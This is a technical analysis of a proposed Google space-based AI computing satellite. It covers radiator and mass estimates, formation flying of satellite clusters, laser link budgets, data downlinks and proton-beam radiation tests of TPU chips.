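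A real radiator also absorbs heat, mainly infrared radiation from Earth. The last column of the table assumes that the panel lies parallel to the ground at 650 km, edge-on to the Sun, and that Earth gives off 240 W per square metre.

| Radiator temperature | Emitted per side | Panel for 100 kW, no absorbed heat | Panel for 100 kW, with heat from Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20°C | 377 W/m² | 133 m² | 174 m² |
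| 35°C | 460 W/m² | 109 m² | 135 m² |
| 45°C | 523 W/m² | 96 m² | 115 m² |
| 60°C | 629 W/m² | 80 m² | 93 m² |
| 80°C | 794 W/m² | 63 m² | 71 m² |

Turning the panel edge-on to Earth as well as the Sun would reduce the area needed at 60°C from 93 to 87 square metres. But on a dawn-dusk orbit, the panel would then fly broadside through the thin air, adding drag for the whole mission, so the larger panel is probably better.

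A hotter radiator can be smaller, but the chips have to be hotter than the radiator. Gaalema and colleagues estimate that a liquid-cooled Nvidia chip runs at 85 to 90°C when its coolant is at 45°C, and reaches its limit of about 105°C when the coolant is at 60°C. A radiator at 80°C would need a cooling system with a much smaller temperature drop between chip and radiator than today's systems have.

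Hotter chips also waste more power, because more current leaks through their transistors. In the same study, the energy needed to produce one token (a word or piece of a word) rises from 0.213 joules with 45°C coolant to 0.274 joules with 60°C coolant. To do the same work, the hotter satellite would need about 29% more electricity and a correspondingly larger solar array. Its radiator would have to shed 129 kW and, ignoring heat from Earth, would cover 102 square metres, compared with 96 square metres at 45°C. The energy figures are extrapolated from one published operating point of one Nvidia chip, so a TPU may behave differently, but they suggest that 45°C is a better target than 60°C.

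### Is cooling in space free, or impossible?

The satellite has to radiate its heat away, because a vacuum has no air or water to carry it off. The cold of space helps, since a radiator facing deep space gets almost no heat back. This design uses no cooling water and little electricity for cooling, but it needs a radiator of around 100 square metres that has to fold up for launch and then open correctly.

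The possible saving is also modest. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite figures showing that US data centers use 1.09 to 1.4 times as much electricity as their computers alone. Cooling is usually the largest part of the difference. Even if operating in space eliminated all of this overhead, it would save only 8% to 29% of the total electricity.

Spacecraft can shed a rack's worth of heat in a vacuum, although critics sometimes call cooling there impossible. The main ammonia cooling system of the International Space Station can shed about 70 kW, the same order as the heat from one Ironwood rack. The example satellite's solar array sheds even more. About 505 kW of sunlight falls on it. With the 82% absorption that Gaalema and colleagues assume for solar cells, the array takes in about 414 kW and turns 100 kW into electricity. It radiates the other 314 kW from its front and back at roughly 30°C,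 without pipes or pumps.

A large, thin surface cools easily in space. It is much harder to move a kilowatt of heat from each small chip to the about one square metre of radiator it needs without a large drop in temperature. Engineers know how to do this, but have not yet done it at 100 kW in a satellite light enough to launch by the thousand.

### Estimating the mass

The Starlink v2 mini weighs 575 kg and has an estimated power of 28 kW, or about 20.5 kg per kilowatt. At that ratio, a 100 kW satellite would weigh 2,050 kg. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues call Starlink the best satellite in its class, and the others in their comparison are much heavier for their power. An earlier Starlink model weighs 37 kg per kilowatt and a OneWeb internet satellite weighs 188. At those ratios, the 100 kW satellite would weigh 3.7 and 19 tonnes, respectively.

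Starlink is still a poor model for cooling a computer in orbit, because it does not have to shed anything like 28 kW continuously. Its panels could produce that much in full sunlight, but its orbits usually take it through Earth's shadow, so its electronics cannot use 28 kW all the time. A satellite full of TPUs would run near full power almost all year.

Four items therefore need to be added to the 2,050 kg. Google has not published the mass of a TPU rack. A comparable Nvidia rack with 72 chips weighs about 1.4 tonnes, and a flight version without the cabinet and other ground equipment might weigh as little as 0.5 tonnes. A reasonable assumption for an unfolding radiator panel is 5 to 10 kg per square metre, including its heat pipes. The design paper's 10 mm of aluminum shielding weighs 27 kg per square metre. A compact box around the electronics has a surface area of about 10 square metres,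 and spreading the boards out to cool them could double that area.

| Part | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Array and spacecraft at Starlink's ratio | 2,050 kg | 2,050 kg |
| Rack hardware | 500 kg | 1,400 kg |
| Radiator, 93 m² | 470 kg | 930 kg |
| Shielding | 270 kg | 540 kg |
| Eclipse battery | 50 kg | 450 kg |
| Total | 3,340 kg | 5,370 kg |

The total counts some mass twice, because Starlink's ratio already includes antennas, electronics and a battery. It also omits spare computing hardware. A fair estimate is 3 to 5 tonnes, or 30 to 50 kg per kilowatt. A heavy-lift rocket could carry several satellites of that mass at once, although their folded arrays and radiators may fill the available space before the rocket reaches its weight limit.

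### Separate parts or integrated panels

All these estimates assume a satellite with a separate computer, solar array and radiator. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also describe their work so far as a "relatively conventional" design with separate parts. They expect mass production eventually to favor a design that combines the computer, radiator and power supply, much as smartphone makers combined many chips into one.

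Gaalema and colleagues, at the University of Austin, have worked out one such design. Each panel is about 1.7 metres square and 6.4 mm thick. Solar cells cover the front. Behind them, across an insulating gap, is a vapor chamber, a flat heat pipe whose back surface is the radiator. A small computing module between the two uses the panel's 1 kW of electricity. Heat therefore travels no more than about a metre from the chips, which run at about 41°C instead of 90°C or more. The radiator also supports the solar cells, so the satellite needs no separate frame for them.

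| Part of the integrated panel | Mass per square metre |
|---|---|
| Solar cells and their wiring | 0.52 kg |
| Computing module, shielding and data wiring | 0.23 kg |
| Radiator, vapor chamber and structure | 2.40 kg |
| Total | 3.15 kg |

The whole satellite would be a strip about 20 metres wide and 2.2 km long, rolled around a central cylinder to fit in a SpaceX Starship. It would supply about 16 MW and weigh about 150 tonnes, or about 9 kg per kilowatt (112 kW per tonne). That is less than half of Starlink's mass per kilowatt and less than a third of the lowest total estimated above for separate parts. At the same ratio, 100 kW of panels would weigh 0.9 tonnes.

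The study assumes custom designs for every component, including solar cells made of silicon and perovskite, a newer material with little track record in orbit. The computing hardware for 100 kW would weigh about 67 kg, whereas a flight version of an existing rack might weigh 500 kg or more. The chips also have light shielding, with 3 mm of polyethylene on one side and 3 mm of silicon carbide on the other. Per square metre, these layers weigh about a tenth and a quarter as much, respectively, as 10 mm of aluminum. Yet the study places the satellite at 1,000 km, where radiation is stronger than at 650 km.

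It also assumes that there are no eclipses at that altitude, but the longest last 13 minutes. Under the assumptions used above for the example satellite, a battery that could run 16 MW of chips through an eclipse that long would add nearly 50 tonnes. Turning the chips off would remove the need for a battery, but such thin panels store very little heat, so the water in an idle panel's vapor chamber would begin to freeze after about four minutes of darkness. Engineers could probably solve this with another fluid or a design that tolerates freezing, but either would add some mass.

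Integrated panels are thus promising for a large fleet but unlikely for early 2029. Google has just over two years until the launch window, and integrated panels would require new chips, cells and vapor chambers at the same time. With separate parts, it could use existing TPU boards, test the computer on the ground as one unit, and buy much of the remaining spacecraft from an existing satellite manufacturer. The mass saved by integrated panels matters little when one rocket carries only a few satellites.

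### Spare hardware in place of repair

In Google's data centers, technicians replace failed TPUs by hand, which is cheap and routine. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues note that this is not feasible in orbit and suggest that the simplest solution is "redundant provisioning", or launching more hardware than the job needs.

On the ground, Google keeps its spares in other racks. An Ironwood superpod can run four large jobs on 128 of its racks and hold the other 16 in reserve. When a unit fails, optical switches redirect the fibers to a spare rack, and the faulty unit goes for repair. Google rejected the alternative of putting spare chips in every rack. Jouppi and colleagues concluded that the spares and the extra switches to connect them could take up nearly half the rack. A satellite with a single rack would have to carry its spare chips in that rack, unless it has fast links to its neighbors.

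The host computers matter more than the TPUs in this respect. Jouppi and colleagues identify them as the main threat to a TPU supercomputer's availability, because when one host fails, its four TPUs become unusable. If each set of one host and four TPUs has a 2% chance of failing permanently in a year, the example satellite would have on average 58 of its 64 chips working after five years, and a 20% chance that all 16 sets were still working. At 5% a year, it would have about 50 working chips and a 2% chance of a complete set. These failure rates are assumptions, and radiation or launch vibration could make the real rates higher.

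A satellite that must finish its mission with 64 working chips would, on average, need 18 sets at launch at the lower failure rate and 21 at the higher. The lower figure is 12.5% more than the 16 that hold 64 chips, the same proportion as the spare racks in a superpod. Google could also accept a gradual decline in capacity. Ironwood's software can already run jobs on as few as four chips, so losing one set would reduce the satellite's inference capacity by about a sixteenth. Training across the whole rack is more fragile, because losing one set breaks the grid that connects the chips. The job would have to restart from its last saved state on a smaller part of the grid.

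Cooler chips would reduce the need for spares. According to ServeTheHome's account of Google's presentation, chip wear roughly doubles with every 10 to 15°C rise in temperature. Running the radiator at 45°C instead of 60°C would keep the chips about 15°C cooler, which would roughly halve the wear and also save electricity. The radiator would need about 22 square metres of extra panel, adding 110 to 220 kg at 5 to 10 kg per square metre.

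Google could also use whole satellites as spares, as it does with racks on the ground. This is expensive in a small group, since one spare among five satellites is a fifth of the hardware. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Infrastructure in Space* that satellites with identical processors are not interchangeable if they differ in temperature, stored energy or contact with the ground. Satellites flying a few hundred metres apart on a dawn-dusk orbit would differ much less in these respects than those in a scattered fleet. One could take over another's work fairly easily if the group can hold its formation and its laser links are fast enough.

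## Simulations of a satellite cluster and its laser links

The links between satellites would largely determine how fast a cluster could train a model, because its chips have to combine their results at every step before any of them can continue. Li and colleagues note that both training and large-scale inference assume fast, lossless, always-on links between chips in the same place. They conclude that an ordinary satellite network cannot provide such links, because its connections come and go as the satellites move. Satellites in a tight cluster never lose sight of one another, so their links could stay on, but those links would also have to be far faster than any laser link now on the market. Figures below without a named source are calculated from stated assumptions.

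### The bandwidth gap

Google specifies 1,200 gigabytes per second of bandwidth between each Ironwood TPU chip and its six neighbors, counting both directions. That is 800 gigabits per second (Gbps) each way on every connection. Each face of a rack's 4 × 4 × 4 cube has 16 chips, so up to 12,800 Gbps can pass through each face to the next rack. The fastest commercial laser links between satellites, at 100 Gbps, could carry less than 1% of that traffic.

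Exchanging 2 TB of data between two satellites, about the size of a trillion-parameter model, would take 160 seconds at 100 Gbps but less than two seconds at 9.6 Tbps, the speed that Agüera y Arcas and colleagues propose for a single laser link. Training repeats large exchanges many thousands of times, so on the slower link the chips would sit idle most of the time.

Engineers could also reduce the traffic with DiLoCo, a training method in which separate groups of chips work alone for hundreds of steps before combining their results. The 2025 design paper mentions DiLoCo as a way to tolerate network faults. The method also weakens the case for tight clusters, since satellites far apart could use it over existing lasers. Google would still need fast links to split one large model across several satellites, because the pieces have to communicate within every step.

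### The link budget

A link budget compares the light that reaches a receiver with the light the receiver needs. For long distances, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues use the Friis formula:

received power = P × G₁ × G₂ × (λ/4πd)² × L

P is the transmitted power, 5 watts. G₁ and G₂ are the gains of the two telescopes, which measure how strongly each concentrates light compared with a source that shines evenly in all directions. For a telescope 10 cm across, the gain is about 32 billion. The wavelength λ is 1.55 micrometres, which is in the infrared. The distance is d, and L accounts for the loss of half the light along the way.

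At 5,000 km, a typical distance for existing links, the formula gives 1.6 microwatts. *Low-Latency MoE Inference in Space Data Centers* (2026) writes the same law in terms of the telescopes' diameters, which makes it easier to see why so little power arrives. The beam has spread to a radius of at least 95 metres by the time it reaches the receiver, so a 10 cm telescope catches about a millionth of it, before other losses.

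A conventional long-range link needs to receive only about one microwatt of light. Google wants to use the transceivers that data centers use for optical fiber, which are much faster but need about 10 microwatts each. Each transceiver sends 400 Gbps at its own wavelength, and 24 of them can share one telescope, as they would share one fiber. Together they carry 9.6 Tbps and need 240 microwatts, 150 times what arrives from 5,000 km away. The paper suggests that packing the wavelengths more tightly might let one telescope carry 12.8 Tbps, which is also the traffic across one face of an Ironwood rack.

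Received power falls with the square of distance, and the formula gives 240 microwatts at about 400 km. The paper puts the limit at about 300 km, which leaves some margin.

Google's original summary, *Exploring a space-based, scalable AI infrastructure system design* (Beals, 2025), stated that the link needed a formation of "kilometers or less", while the revised design paper gives "hundreds of kilometers, or less". The power budget therefore does not require the satellites to fly as close as the planned 100 to 200 metres. Flying closer reduces delay, since light takes a millisecond to cross 300 km but less than a microsecond to cross 200 metres. Short range also allows one telescope to send several beams.

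### Fitting more beams into one telescope

A laser beam has a narrowest point, or waist, and widens on either side of it. If the waist has radius w₀, the radius at a distance z from it is

w = w₀ × √(1 + (z/z₀)²), where z₀ = πw₀²/λ

With the waist halfway between two satellites, each telescope is half the link distance away. For a given distance, the beam at the telescopes is as narrow as it can be when half the link distance equals z₀. The radius there, a, is then √2 times w₀, so w₀² = a²/2 and

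link distance = 2z₀ = 2πw₀²/λ = πa²/λ

For a 10 cm telescope, a is 5 cm and the distance is 5.07 km, which matches the paper's figure of about 5 km. Over a longer link, a beam that starts at this width spreads wider than the receiving telescope. Shorter links need only part of the aperture, leaving room for other beams. The distance is proportional to the square of the radius, so beams half as wide work up to about 1.25 km and beams a quarter as wide up to 0.32 km.

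| Link distance | Beams in a 10 cm aperture | Capacity each way | Transceivers at each end | Pointing accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 1 | 9.6 Tbps | 24 | 1.0 microradian |
| 1.25 km | 4 (2 × 2) | 38 Tbps | 96 | 2.0 microradians |
| 0.32 km | 16 (4 × 4) | 154 Tbps | 384 | 3.9 microradians |

These are best-case distances, because the derivation assumes perfect beams and no shaking. The extra capacity also requires more power. If each transceiver used 20 watts, a satellite's single-beam links to four neighbors would use about 2 kW. With 16 beams to each neighbor, the links would use about 31 kW, nearly a third of the example satellite's supply. Google has so far tested one pair of transceivers, on a laboratory bench at 1.6 Tbps in both directions combined.

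The last column follows the paper's rule that a beam may wander by no more than 10% of the aperture's radius. For the 5 km link, that is 5 mm, or one microradian. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues consider this well within what commercial terminals have demonstrated, since they hold links over thousands of kilometres. *Terahertz Inter-Satellite Links* (2026), however, describes sub-microradian pointing as difficult to sustain when a satellite vibrates or changes temperature. *Heterogeneous Space Data Centers* (2026) also identifies aiming and finding the other satellite, rather than laser power, as the limit on today's links.

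Close formations have an advantage because their shorter links need less accurate pointing. But a rack-scale satellite has long, flexible solar wings and perhaps coolant pumps, so it may shake more than a small communications satellite. A narrow beam also reaches only one neighbor, so a satellite with four neighbors needs four terminals.

### How satellites stay together without thrust

Two satellites a few hundred metres apart cannot simply hold still relative to each other, unless one is directly ahead of the other on the same orbit. The Hill-Clohessy-Wiltshire equations describe how one moves as seen from the other, when the other is on a circular orbit:

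x″ = 3n²x + 2ny′

y″ = −2nx′

z″ = −n²z

Here x is the height above the reference satellite, y is the distance ahead of it, and z is the distance to the side. One prime marks a velocity, and two primes mark an acceleration. The constant n is the orbit's angular speed, 0.00107 radians per second at 650 km.

Most solutions drift apart, because satellites on orbits of different sizes take different times to go around. If the two orbits are the same size, and the second is slightly elliptical, the solution repeats:

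x = A cos(nt), y = −2A sin(nt)

The second satellite moves more slowly than the reference at the high point of its orbit and slips behind, then moves faster at the low point and catches up. It traces an ellipse around the reference once per orbit, always twice as long as it is tall. The z equation is separate, so a satellite can also swing from side to side without disturbing this motion.

Google's example cluster consists of 81 satellites on nested ellipses of this kind. The outermost satellites move up to 1 km ahead of or behind the cluster's center and up to 500 metres above or below it. The satellites form a square grid in the orbital plane, and the distance between neighbors varies between about 100 and 200 metres. To an observer who does not turn with the orbit, the cluster's long axis turns once per orbit. An ellipse looks the same after half a turn, so the cluster's shape goes through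 two cycles in each 98-minute orbit.

To the same observer, the direction from one satellite to its neighbor swings by only about 19° to either side. A satellite that keeps facing the Sun also hardly turns, so its laser terminals need only a modest range of movement. But they have to move constantly, because the direction changes by up to one microradian every millisecond, which equals the whole pointing allowance of a 5 km link.

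Earth's equatorial bulge, which keeps the orbit facing the Sun, also distorts the cluster slightly. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues found that changing the axis ratio of the satellites' elliptical paths around the cluster's center from 2:1 to 2:1.0037 reduces the drift to less than 3 metres per second per year for each kilometre from the center. The change extends the outermost ellipse about 2 metres farther above and below the center. Over five years, the outermost satellites would need less than 15 metres per second of correction, a small amount for an electric thruster.

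The paper calls this calculation "simplistic". The simulated satellites fall freely under Earth's gravity, including the effect of its equatorial bulge. The model leaves out air drag, sunlight pressure, sensor errors, thrusters and failures. The paper acknowledges that drag might affect some satellites more than others. It also proposes using machine learning to develop a controller, but does not present one. The simulation therefore shows that gravity allows such a cluster, but does not test whether engineers could control it.

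### Adding drag, sunlight and failures

In *Decentralized Formation Control with Differential Drag for Close-Proximity Satellite Clusters* (2026), McKeen and Manchester of MIT later simulated a controller for the same cluster. They modeled satellites like the Starlink v2 mini, with a span of 35 metres, and included drag, the pressure of sunlight and a navigation error of 1 metre.

The satellites steer mostly without fuel. Each one tilts its panels by up to 20° away from the Sun, which changes the push it receives from air and sunlight and reduces its power by at most 6%. Thrusters fire only sideways, away from most neighbors. Across nine simulated combinations of Sun angle and air density, the satellites stayed within about 3 metres of their assigned places on average. In the longest run, 600 orbits or 41 days, the error did not grow. This is good evidence that a healthy cluster can hold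 its shape for weeks. However, a mission would last years, and the researchers have not proved that the controller is always stable.

A failed satellite is the harder problem because it drifts mainly forward or backward along the orbit, and in Google's flat layout every neighbor crosses that same line twice per orbit. McKeen and Manchester compared this layout with a three-dimensional grid, in which each satellite also swings sideways. They timed the swings so that two satellites are well apart sideways whenever they are at the same height, which lets one drift past the other without hitting it.

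The table shows the share of simulated cases in which no two satellites came within a set distance of each other during the first five days.

| Failure | Flat layout, 35 m limit | 3D grid, 35 m limit | 3D grid, 70 m limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One satellite stops steering but still faces the Sun | 0% | 85% | 60% |
| One satellite loses control of its orientation | 0% | 96% | 87% |
| One satellite gets an accidental push of 5 cm/s | 0.2% | 77% | 25% |
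| All satellites lose control | 0% | 99.6% | 12% |

In the flat layout, satellites came too close within hours. In the 3D grid with the 35-metre limit, 99% of cases stayed safe for 1.6 days after one satellite stopped steering, but for only 23 minutes after an accidental push. Ground operators might not be in contact during those 23 minutes, so the satellites would have to dodge automatically.

The safer grid needs more fuel. Earth's bulge slowly turns the sideways pattern out of step with the up-and-down one, and thrusters have to keep the two aligned. In average solar conditions, the typical satellite needs 78 metres per second of velocity change over three years, compared with 21.5 in the flat layout. Even so, the worst-placed satellite needs less than 4 kg of propellant at the peak of solar activity. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had already suggested sideways motion as an option for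 safety. Since it requires so little propellant, Google would be unwise to fly the flat layout it published.

### Would rack-scale satellites fit?

Neither Google's simulation nor the MIT one includes the much larger satellites that Google now plans. The example satellite has 371 square metres of solar panel, and whether it fits in a cluster depends on the panel's shape. With two wings 3 metres wide, like those in the MIT model, it would span about 127 metres, more than the smallest distance between neighboring satellites. Wings 6 metres wide would reduce the span to about 65 metres, close to the 70 to 75 metres of SpaceX's approved satellites. A single square panel would measure 19 metres on each side.

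In *Designing Dense Satellite Clusters for Distributed Space-based Datacenters*, Pénot and Balakrishnan (2026) calculated when satellites 100 metres apart would shade one another, treating each satellite as a disc facing the Sun. In Google's flat layout, shading begins only when the disc's radius reaches 50 metres, because the Sun shines almost straight down on the orbital plane. The example satellite with 6-metre wings has a half-span of about 33 metres, so it would not shade its neighbours.

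The simulations placed the Sun 8° from the perpendicular to the orbital plane, but by the orbit calculations above, the angle reaches 31° at the worst solstice. At that angle, satellites 100 metres apart can appear only 85 metres apart as seen from the Sun, which lowers the limit to about 43 metres. The example satellite still meets this limit, by a smaller margin.

Denser layouts would not suit Google's satellites, because they could shade one another. Pénot and Balakrishnan also designed a flat cluster that fits 367 satellites into the same 1 km radius, more than four times as many as Google's. They tilted the cluster by 60° to the orbital plane, which turns the satellites' 2:1 ellipses into circles. The formation then rotates like a solid wheel, with fixed distances between satellites, and a hexagonal grid packs them more tightly. The tilt makes laser links simpler, but sunlight arrives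 at a low angle, and shading begins at a satellite radius of 19 metres. At the worst solstice, the Sun would pass through the plane of the wheel on every orbit, so satellites could shade one another whatever their size. In a third design, which fills a sphere with stacked planes, shading begins at a satellite radius of 3 metres.

Neighboring satellites are less of an obstacle to lasers and heat. In both of their designs, Pénot and Balakrishnan found enough permanently clear laser paths for satellites up to 15 metres in radius, the largest they tested. A 371-square-metre panel 100 metres away covers about 0.3% of the sky, so it would hardly affect a radiator.

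Collisions are a bigger concern. Two satellites that each span 65 metres can touch when their centers are 65 metres apart, so the 70-metre column of the failure table applies. In that column, four in ten cases had a close approach within five days after one satellite stopped steering. The example satellite is also harder to move. At 3 to 5 tonnes, it has 1.5 to 2.5 times as much mass per square metre of panel as the simulated one, so air and sunlight steer it more weakly. In McKeen and Manchester's emergency maneuver, a small electric thruster fires for about two minutes, and the satellite moves 35 metres over the next quarter of an orbit. The heavier satellite would have to fire the same thruster for 11 to 18 minutes, so it would need several thrusters or a stronger type.

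The simplest remedy is to fly the satellites farther apart. At 1.25 km, the laser calculations still give 38 Tbps per link, shading disappears, and a drifting satellite takes much longer to reach its neighbor. Spacing of 100 to 200 metres makes sense for fitting many satellites into a small space, which a mission of only a few doesn't need to do.

### What "several" satellites could test

Two satellites are enough to test a laser link, and Google already plans to try one between its two Planet prototypes. The 2029 satellites could use such a link to carry real TPU traffic between racks. They could start several kilometres apart with one beam and move closer in stages to test the predicted gain in capacity at each distance.

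Testing formation control takes only a few more satellites. In McKeen and Manchester's scheme, satellites share their positions and steer relative to the group's average, so the formation doesn't depend on a single leader. Operators could test this with four or five satellites, and could switch off one satellite's steering at a safe distance to see whether it drifts as predicted. A small group is a stricter test in one way, because a false position report from one satellite shifts the average by a fifth of the error in a group of five, but by about 1% in a group of 81.

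If the rocket releases a satellite with a speed error of 1 cm per second along the orbit, the orbit's size changes by 19 metres and the satellite drifts about 180 metres away on each circuit. In the simulations, tilting the panels could bring satellites into formation when their starting errors averaged 26 metres, but not when they averaged 35 metres. A small thruster correction at the start made this possible with average errors of 173 metres. Several satellites passed too close to others while moving into place, so Google would probably release its satellites well apart and bring them together over days or weeks.

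Flying a handful of satellites could not show that a cluster of 81 works. Five satellites form 10 pairs that could collide, while 81 form 3,240. Surrounding even one satellite with a complete ring of neighbors in Google's grid takes nine satellites in total.

The network would also be different, because five satellites with four laser terminals each could all connect directly. In a grid of 81 where each satellite links only to its neighbors, data may have to pass through as many as 14 links, and the satellites near the middle become congested. Pénot and Balakrishnan instead propose copying the network of a data center, with some satellites acting only as switches. In a cluster of 81 with ten links per switch, a full network of this kind would use half the satellites for switching. Google would therefore learn little in 2029 about the traffic problems of a large cluster, or about how much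 computing it would have to give up to solve them.

### Getting data to the ground

The link to Earth can be far slower than the links between satellites, because questions and answers are small compared with the data that chips exchange. At the 0.213 joules per token estimated earlier for an Nvidia chip, a 69 kW rack would produce about 320,000 tokens per second. As plain text, at four bytes per token, that is about 10 Mbps. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (2025) also allows for images, audio and video, and estimates 20 Gbps for 2 MW of inference, or about 1 Gbps for the example satellite.

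These averages assume constant contact. A single polar station could contact a satellite at 650 km for at most about nine minutes of each orbit, so the satellite would have to send its data about 11 times as fast. Text would need roughly 110 megabits per second, which is easy by radio, and the heavier traffic would need 11 Gbps. The same study puts a current Starlink satellite's capacity to the ground at about 20 Gbps, but Starlink has a large network of ground stations. Google's view that radio is enough for a pilot is therefore sound for text, and for other work if the satellites can delay sending data or use several stations.

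Uploading a new 2 TB model over a 1 Gbps radio link would take about 30 passes, or two days with one polar station. Google could avoid most of this delay by loading models before launch and sending only small updates.

A larger fleet would need lasers. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite a record of 200 Gbps between low orbit and the ground, which NASA's TBIRD experiment set in 2023. *Heterogeneous Space Data Centers*, published in October 2026, still gives 100 to 200 Gbps as the best demonstrated rate. Sustained rates are much lower because clouds, pointing and scheduling use up much of the contact time. Air turbulence also bends and breaks up the beam, which does not affect links between satellites.

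Even at the record speed, a ground link would carry only about 2% as much data as one 9.6 Tbps link in orbit, so Google could not split a training job between satellites and a data center without a method like DiLoCo. Relay networks may eventually be faster. Luxembourg Space Agency's *Blue Origin* gives a design speed of up to 6 Tbps for the planned TeraWave network, but the 2029 satellites could use it only if they carried compatible terminals and the network was ready in time.

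## Laboratory tests of the laser link and the TPU chips

The cluster simulations assume that the lasers and chips will work in orbit. Google has tested both on the ground, running a laser link on a laboratory bench and exposing a TPU and its host computer to a proton beam. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues describe the link test in one sentence and the radiation test in much more detail. Figures below without a named source are new calculations from the published results.

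### The laser link on the bench

The bench demonstrator used off-the-shelf parts to send 800 Gbps each way, or 1.6 Tbps in total, across a short open path. Beals specifies that it used a single pair of transceivers. One connection between neighboring Ironwood chips runs at the same speed, so 16 transceiver pairs would match the traffic across one face of a rack.

In a satellite link, light must cross a gap from one glass fiber into another whose core is about a hundredth of a millimetre wide. The demonstrator is good evidence that commercial hardware can do this at full speed when nothing moves. It ran twice as fast as each transceiver in the planned 9.6 Tbps link, but that link needs 24 transceivers to share one telescope. Google has not reported testing a shared telescope or several beams side by side.

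Distance is probably the least worrying omission from the bench test, because the link budget leaves plenty of light at a few kilometres. Pointing is a bigger omission, because both ends of the link stand still on a bench, while in orbit each telescope has to track a moving neighbor from a satellite that shakes. The bench result is therefore weak evidence that a link would stay connected in orbit.

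The Doppler shift caused by the satellites' relative motion should be harmless. Neighbors in Google's example cluster approach and recede at no more than about 0.1 metres per second, which shifts the frequency of the laser light by at most about 70 kHz. Receivers built for fiber already tolerate frequency mismatches thousands of times larger. Between satellites on crossing orbits, the shift can reach several gigahertz.

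The demonstrator did not have to work in a vacuum either, where there is no air to cool the transceivers. Lens mounts also expand and contract as the temperature changes, and a misalignment of a few micrometres can push the light off the fiber's core. A vacuum chamber with heaters and cold plates could test for both problems before launch. Google tested the TPU and its host with a proton beam but has not reported a radiation test of the transceivers.

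The design paper does not give the path length, the test duration or the error rate. The error rate matters because training needs links that lose almost no data.

### Gradual and sudden radiation damage

Radiation can gradually wear out a chip. Particles passing through it leave electric charge trapped in its insulating layers, which changes how the transistors switch until the chip slows down or fails. Engineers track this damage by the total dose, in rads or thousands of rads (krad).

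A single particle can also cause a sudden fault by freeing a burst of charge inside a transistor, which can flip a stored bit or send a false pulse through a circuit. Move the Needle's *Indiana University and imec to test chips for space radiation* (2026) explains that a device may keep operating with the altered information until the error is corrected or overwritten. Most of these faults do no lasting harm to the hardware, but a few can destroy it.

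*Safe-NEureka* (2026), which presents an AI accelerator for satellites, points out that many arithmetic units in AI chips depend on shared parts such as schedulers, so one fault in a shared part can corrupt the work of many units. The fast clocks and low voltages that make these chips efficient also make them more vulnerable to false pulses.

Satellite builders can buy radiation-hardened chips, but *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) describes these as costly, slower and several manufacturing generations behind, and rules them out for affordable AI computing in orbit. Google therefore needs ordinary TPUs to survive the radiation and software to handle their errors.

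### A TPU in a proton beam

Google tested Trillium, the TPU generation before Ironwood, together with its AMD host server at the Crocker Nuclear Laboratory of the University of California, Davis. A cyclotron there produces protons with an energy of 67 million electronvolts (MeV). The researchers left the heatsinks on so that the chip could run at full power. The large heatsink on top would have blocked the beam, so they fired from below, through about 1 mm of aluminum, a smaller heatsink and the circuit board. These layers slowed the protons, which reached the chip at a range of lower energies. The beam was 8 cm wide, enough to cover the processor and the stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it.

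At its weakest, the beam delivered about 2 rad a minute, some 7,000 times the average rate Google expects in orbit. At its strongest, it could deliver five years' worth of the radiation expected in orbit in 45 seconds.

During the radiation tests, the chip ran three kinds of software. Memory tests wrote patterns to memory and read them back, logging each error without stopping. Compute tests worked the arithmetic units hard with little memory traffic. Transformer tests ran a complete transformer, the type of model behind modern chatbots. The compute and transformer tests stopped at the first significant error, so the researchers could measure how much radiation it took to cause one.

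Google expects a radiation dose of about 750 rad over five years behind 10 mm of aluminum. The memory tests began to show irregularities at 2 krad, 2.7 times the expected dose. The other tests kept working up to 15 krad, which was 20 times the expected dose and the highest given to a single chip. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues attributed no permanent failure to accumulated dose.

A margin this wide makes it unlikely that gradual damage would end a well-shielded mission early, but individual chips vary, and a rack has 64 of them. The speed of the test also adds some uncertainty. A dose delivered in minutes often does more harm than the same dose spread over years, because trapped charge has less time to leak away, but for some components the slower dose does more harm. *Space AI* (2025), a survey, reports a less reassuring result for Nvidia's Jetson Nano, a small computer for robots and cameras,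 which kept operating under moderate exposure but with noticeably worse performance.

### Error rates for a whole rack

Sudden faults were much more common than permanent damage. Based on Google's results, the number of events a year on the example satellite is the number of chips times the yearly dose, divided by the dose per event. For silent data corruption, that is 64 × 150 ÷ 17, or about 565. The table assumes 16 host computers, as in an Ironwood rack.

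| Fault | Dose per event | Events per year | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent data corruption | 14.4 to 20 rad per chip | 480 to 667 | 13 to 18 hours |
| Uncorrectable memory error | 44 rad per chip | 218 | 40 hours |
| TPU crash | 5,000 rad per chip | 2 | 6 months |
| Host crash, from its processor | 450 rad per host | 5 | 10 weeks |
| Host crash, from its memory | 400 rad per host | 6 | 2 months |

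At the middle value of 17 rad, a silent error occurs every 15 to 16 hours. The memory figure is the best supported because it averages over 203 events, so its statistical error is about 7%. The TPU crash rate is much less certain because even 15 krad on one chip would produce only about three crashes at that rate.

Each host crash would stop four TPUs until the host restarted. An independent experiment supports the order of magnitude of Google's crash rate. Memon, Graczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Proton Irradiation Characterization of an Open-Source ML Accelerator*, irradiated a small Linux computer with a built-in AI accelerator and recorded seven interruptions, or about one for every 6 billion protons per square centimetre. Restarting the program fixed two of them, and the other five required a reboot, a board reset or a power cycle. Google's two host crash rates combine to about one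 crash for every 1.7 billion protons per square centimetre. Agreement within a factor of four is reasonable for such different machines.

The memory errors are frequent but easier to handle than silent ones, because the system detects them. Memory chips store extra bits, known as an error-correcting code, with the data. The most common codes can repair one flipped bit and detect two, but cannot reliably handle three or more (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, 2026). This limit matters more in stacked memory because, according to *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals* (2026), a particle can upset a cluster of adjacent cells instead of just one. In Google's test an uncorrectable error halted the program. The researchers couldn't count the errors that the code had repaired, because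 the memory reports these only above a threshold set by its manufacturer.

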